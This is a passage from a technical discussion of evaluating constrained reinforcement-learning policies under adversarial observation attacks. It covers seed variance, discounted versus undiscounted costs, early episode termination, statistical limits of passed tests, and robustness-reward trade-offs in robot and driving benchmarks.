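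Failures can also be rare within a seed. In the TCRL study, the defended Ball-Circle policies had a mean cost of 8.6 under the unlinked attack, with a standard deviation of 39.5. These figures are consistent with a cost of about 190 in 4.5% of episodes and none in the rest. If a single policy behaved this way, a 50-episode test would have a 10% chance of including no failures.

The number of seeds also affects how reliably methods can be compared. If the standard deviations for Ball-Circle under the linked attack mostly reflect differences between seeds, the gap of 21.5 between the defended policies and TCRL is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap of 0.4 in Car-Circle is well within the noise.

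### Discounting and episodes that end early

The budget in an SA-CMDP limits the discounted cost, but these experiments report undiscounted costs per episode. Since costs are never negative, discounting can only reduce the total. So if a policy's mean episode cost is below the budget, its discounted cost over the same steps is too.

A policy whose episode cost exceeds the budget may still meet a discounted budget. Liu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$, which multiplies a cost in the last of 300 steps by only 0.22. The defended Car-Circle policy's episode cost of 9.0 could therefore correspond to a discounted cost between about 2 and 9, so the policy may or may not have exceeded a discounted budget of 5. In Drone-Run, where an episode lasts 100 steps, the cost of 13.5 corresponds to a discounted cost of at least 8.2, so that policy certainly exceeded the budget. The discounted cost can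 also include steps after the test ends. If the task continues after 200 steps, the later steps can add as much as 73 to the discounted total at a cost of 1 per step.

Varying episode lengths cause a different problem, because a crash that ends an episode also stops its cost from growing. Fan and colleagues observed this in Drone-Circle. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost per episode rose to 54.8 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, then fell to 43.2 at $\epsilon = 0.10$. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that the drone coped better with the larger errors.

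At a cost of 0.264 per step, a full episode of 300 steps would have a total cost of 79, but one that ended after 100 steps would have a total of only 26. That is slightly less than the 27 measured at the smallest radius, where nearly every episode ran to the end.

Reporting the cost per step and the rate of early endings reveals the problem, but the cost function may also need to change. In the driving simulator that Fan and colleagues used, only speeding had a cost. Collisions and leaving the road just ended the episode, so a car that crashed immediately would have stayed within any budget.

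In tests of a small physical robot on an indoor track, every step remaining after the robot left the track counted as a violation. Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps, and the mean cost was 65% of the maximum. Without an attack, it stayed on the track in all 20 runs, and the mean cost was 9% of the maximum.

Even the 9% is not directly comparable to the training budget, because the test used a different cost. The budget allowed the robot to exceed its speed limit in at most 5% of steps, and it did so in 4.2%. The test also counted sharp turns, which the budget did not cover.

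### What a passed test can establish

Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 50 attacked episodes of 200 steps, with a maximum cost of 1 per step. At 95% confidence, the share of episodes with any cost could be as high as 5.8%. If each of those episodes had the maximum cost of 200, the mean cost per episode would be 11.6, more than twice a budget of 5. Ruling out a mean above the budget would take 119 episodes without any cost.

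Running more episodes reduces sampling error but does not make the attack stronger. In the fork-in-the-road example, repeating the greedy attack would have given a cost of 0.5 every time, although the worst case was 9. Passing the test therefore supports a claim only about the tested policy, under the attacks and radii tried, over the episode length used.

Guaranteeing safety against every permitted adversary requires an upper bound on the cost or an exact calculation of it. The general bounds are far too strict for these robots. Suppose $\gamma = 0.995$, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the budget is 5 and the policy incurs no cost under true reports. The coupling bound then guarantees safety only if false reports change the action probabilities by at most 0.013%. Tracing the consequences of each false report can give a less strict certificate, but so far only over short horizons.

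Tests also cannot determine how much reward must be sacrificed to make a policy robust. In Car-Circle, adversarial training with PPO-Lagrangian reduced the unattacked reward from 447 to about 270. With FOCOPS, training against the reward-maximising attack gave a reward of 306 and costs below 2 under the attacks tested, so at least part of the reduction with PPO-Lagrangian probably came from the training method. Finding the smallest possible reduction would require solving the task exactly, which is currently feasible only for a much simplified version.
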